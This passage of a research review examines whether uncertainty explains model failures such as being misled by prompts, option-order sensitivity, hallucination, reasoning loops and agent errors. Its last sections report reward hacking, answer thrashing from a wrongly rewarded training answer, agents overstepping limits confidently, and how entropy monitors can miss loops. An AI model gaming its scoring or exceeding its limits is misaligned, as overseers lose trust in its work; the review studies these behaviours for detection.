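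Misleading material in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. Tran cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which persuasion sometimes raised the probability of a model's answer while changing it from right to wrong. But in Tran's own data, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average when a user's wrong answer displaced a correct one. A document can also mislead a model without contradicting it outright. When Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer, the sentence corrected at most 16% of persistent errors and turned up to 70% of correct answers into wrong ones.

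Misleading text affects a model's uncertainty, so uncertainty measured after the model has read the text can't show whether the model was misled because it was already uncertain. Testing that would require measuring uncertainty before the model reads the text, as Guo and colleagues did for objections. The obvious alternative explanation is that models follow misleading text because developers train them to use the material in the prompt, which helps only when that material is correct.

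### Option order and wording

Uncertainty also offers a simple explanation for why a model's answers change when the options are reordered. Suppose a new order moves 10 percentage points of probability from one option to another. That shift would reverse a choice of 55% to 45% but not one of 95% to 5%, so the model's uncertainty determines whether the new order changes its answer.

*Maya a1* (2026) gives some evidence that uncertainty helps explain why a model's answer can change when the options are reordered. The researchers sorted 951 questions into three equal groups by the model's average confidence across several option orders. The answer changed with the order for 54% of questions in the least confident group, 16% in the middle group and 8% in the most confident. They measured confidence and answer changes in the same runs, so the result doesn't show whether confidence can predict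 changes in advance. The model also picks among options directly instead of writing text one token at a time, which makes it a weak guide to chatbots.

Training is a competing explanation here. In the study, fine-tuning with shuffled options cut the share of questions whose answers depended on the order from about 26% to 7%. Averaging the original model's answers over different orders raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, because most of its errors were the same in every order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar limit in models that state their confidence in words. When a model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders tested, its stated confidence still averaged between 65% and 89%.

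Researchers studying changes in wording have mostly tested whether the confidence score is stable. *Look It Up* (2025) put 100 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with two versions of the request for a confidence score, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble giving stable confidence, especially when they had to choose from a list of verbal descriptions. These results help in judging how reliable confidence scores are, but they don't show that low confidence predicts which answers will change when a user rephrases the question.

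### Repetition and invented facts

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the idea that uncertainty links hallucination to repetition. It describes both as fallback behaviours, which occur when a model can't produce a correct continuation. It places degenerate text between the two. Such text follows a repetitive pattern without copying itself exactly, as in a list of nearly identical sentences.

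To create uncertainty, the researchers asked for more facts than exist. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and left the model to complete the list, although the rings have only five colors. Other prompts asked for works by people with made-up names, such as manga drawn by the non-existent Haru Tanemura. The researchers then classified the items in each list as correct, invented or repeated.

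Stronger models repeated themselves less and invented more. On the prompts about made-up people, invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. Longer pre-training had a similar effect on the ordinary lists. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself early in training and later produced more correct items and more invented ones. Instruction tuning usually had the same effect, though the tuned version of Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject instead.

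When the prompt didn't give a number, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than smaller ones (9.7 compared with 16.4 on average) and invented more (6.2 compared with 2.9), so the demand for 25 items doesn't fully explain the shift. Raising the temperature also replaced repetition with invention. This matters because readers can see at once that a list repeats itself, but may not notice a false item.

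Ivgi and colleagues also found that, within a single list, a model usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself. They compared this order with a random ordering of the same items, and the difference was highly significant. But the comparison is biased towards their result, because an item can count as repeated only if it has already appeared, which pushes repetitions towards the end whatever their cause.

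The main limitation is that the researchers never measured uncertainty. They created it through the task, reasoning that a model can't know facts that don't exist. They also warn that it may not appear in the token probabilities, because once a model has switched to a fallback, the fallback itself can give some tokens high scores. The experiments show how models behave when they lack an answer, but not that a rise in any uncertainty signal precedes or causes that behaviour. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the detailed results come from Pythia.

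Repetition also has well-supported rival explanations. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two. The first is repetitive training text. The paper cites causal evidence from a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced repetition in the output. The second is copying circuits, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and reproduce what followed it. Uncertainty could still determine when these circuits control the output, but it isn't needed to explain why they copy.

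### Why reasoning models loop

Looping became a serious problem again with reasoning models, whose long traces include much checking and backtracking. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school maths contest in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted a response as a loop if the same stretch of text appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it had learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

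Pipis and colleagues attribute this to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the larger model takes the correct next step with a probability of 0.7 and goes back to the start with a probability of 0.3. The smaller model has learned how to go back, which is easy, but can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones. It therefore divides the 0.7 equally among five steps. In general, with a probability $p$ of going back and $n$ steps that look alike, greedy decoding goes back whenever

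$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Because 0.3 is greater than 0.14, the smaller model goes back, reaches the same point and goes back again. The entropy of its choice is 1.74 nats, compared with 0.61 for the larger model. Pipis and colleagues don't call this uncertainty, but it fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty well because it comes from something the model failed to learn. This is the clearest account of how uncertainty about the next step could cause a loop.

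They tested the account on an artificial task in which a small model had to find a path through a graph with five branches. When the branches were long, the correct first step was hard to learn. The model looped heavily under greedy decoding and reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a branch. When the branches were shorter, the model learned the first step and almost stopped looping.

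A second version of the task shows that uncertainty isn't enough to produce a loop. Its training examples showed random choices among the five branches, with a restart after each wrong one. The model learned probabilities close to 0.2 for each branch, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same branches. The model reached the goal 44% of the time. Changing the training examples to make already visited branches slightly less likely stopped the looping completely.

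One model looped and the other did not because their training examples differed. The change in uncertainty was far too small to explain the difference in behaviour. In the original examples, the entropy at each choice was 1.61 nats. In the altered ones, after one wrong branch, the probabilities were 0.1 for that branch and 0.225 for each of the others, with an entropy of 1.57 nats.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Loops were most common in some open reasoning models, reaching 62% in one 7-billion-parameter model, but they also occurred in about 5% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on. Some loops repeated digits, typically in long calculations. Others repeated whole statements, and these were much more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones.

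Just before a loop of repeated statements, the trace contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", which mark places where a model turns back or tries something else. Devic and colleagues linked the same kind of high-entropy words to long traces. Duan and colleagues see these words as signs that the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. Before the loop, the sentences already repeated the same ideas in different words. Once the exact repetition began, token entropy fell almost to zero.

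A high-entropy phase followed by a collapse would explain why a single uncertainty threshold works badly for loops. A monitor that reacts only to high entropy would treat the loop itself as the most confident part of the text. Pipis and colleagues also found that confidence grew as a loop continued. They could produce this growth in an artificial task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop.

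But the evidence about the turning points is indirect. Duan and colleagues compared 50 traces that looped with 50 that did not by counting words from a list of tokens that usually have high entropy. They found more turning back before a loop, but did not show that entropy was higher than usual at those words. They also didn't intervene on the entropy, so for real reasoning models the evidence shows only that uncertainty is associated with the start of some loops. The only evidence that not knowing the next step can cause loops comes from the small artificial model, and even there the training examples determined whether uncertainty led to a loop.

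### Agents that fail

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Each step depends on what the agent wrote earlier, so errors at different steps are correlated (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). If an early assumption is wrong, later steps could still look confident because they are consistent with it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested when uncertainty becomes informative. They gave difficult research questions to five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, let them search and read web pages for up to 80 steps, and had them state their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and after 90% of the steps,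 all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search for another. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 85% when it found Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. The early figures reflected searches that the agent later abandoned, so they were of little use for predicting how the run would end.

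On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web browsing, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and a correct final answer was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence. A better comparison would match steps that have the same number of steps left in the run.

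These findings support using uncertainty to decide whether to rerun a task after the agent has finished, but they don't explain the failures. Confidence may be low at the end because the agent never found the page it needed, in which case the failed search caused both the low confidence and the wrong answer.

Other agent failures may produce no signs of uncertainty at any stage. According to *TRACER* (2026), token-level confidence can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. Its risk score therefore takes the largest of four measures at each step, only the first of which is an uncertainty signal: how improbable the text is, how repetitive the agent has become, how badly its actions fit what it has observed, and how poorly it is coordinating with the user. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also found that sequence probability and stated confidence were not enough to identify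 failures in long runs, and instead uses the relations between steps to detect them.

### Answer thrashing and reward hacking

Some behaviour looks like uncertainty but has a more specific cause. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, reports "answer thrashing", in which the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers during training. In one maths problem, it repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, but kept writing 48, and wrote that the error happened because its fingers were possessed.

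Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the training data contained a wrong answer. Here, training had rewarded the model for the wrong answer, 48. Researchers traced the "48" in the text to an internal feature that promoted this number and was already active while the model processed the problem. A separate tool that describes internal states in words suggested that the model represented the problem as a classic one whose standard answer was 48.

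The best explanation is therefore a conflict between a memorised answer and a correct calculation. The next-token probabilities might well have been split between 24 and 48, but that would only describe the conflict, while the wrong training reward explains where 48 came from. Most of the evidence about uncertainty doesn't identify a source in this way. However, the internal analysis covers one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report removing the feature to see whether the thrashing stopped. Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and expects it to be rare outside training.

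This problem arose in training, not while an agent was in use, and Anthropic did not explain it using measurements of uncertainty. It is unclear whether any developer has explained a recent agent incident that way. A developer would need to have recorded the agent's uncertainty before the harmful action and then show that it was higher than in similar runs where the agent behaved well. Even that would show only that uncertainty predicts such actions, not that it causes them. An agent that has learned to finish tasks regardless of the consequences might overstep its limits with complete confidence.

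In their work on U-Space, Braun and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their method can detect another odd behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. To do this, they replaced the words for doubt and certainty with anchor words for a different property. The result therefore suggests that the method for building directions can be used for other concepts, but it provides no evidence that uncertainty causes reward hacking. Researchers could test this by applying the original doubt directions to the same examples and checking whether the readings rise before the model starts to exploit the scoring.
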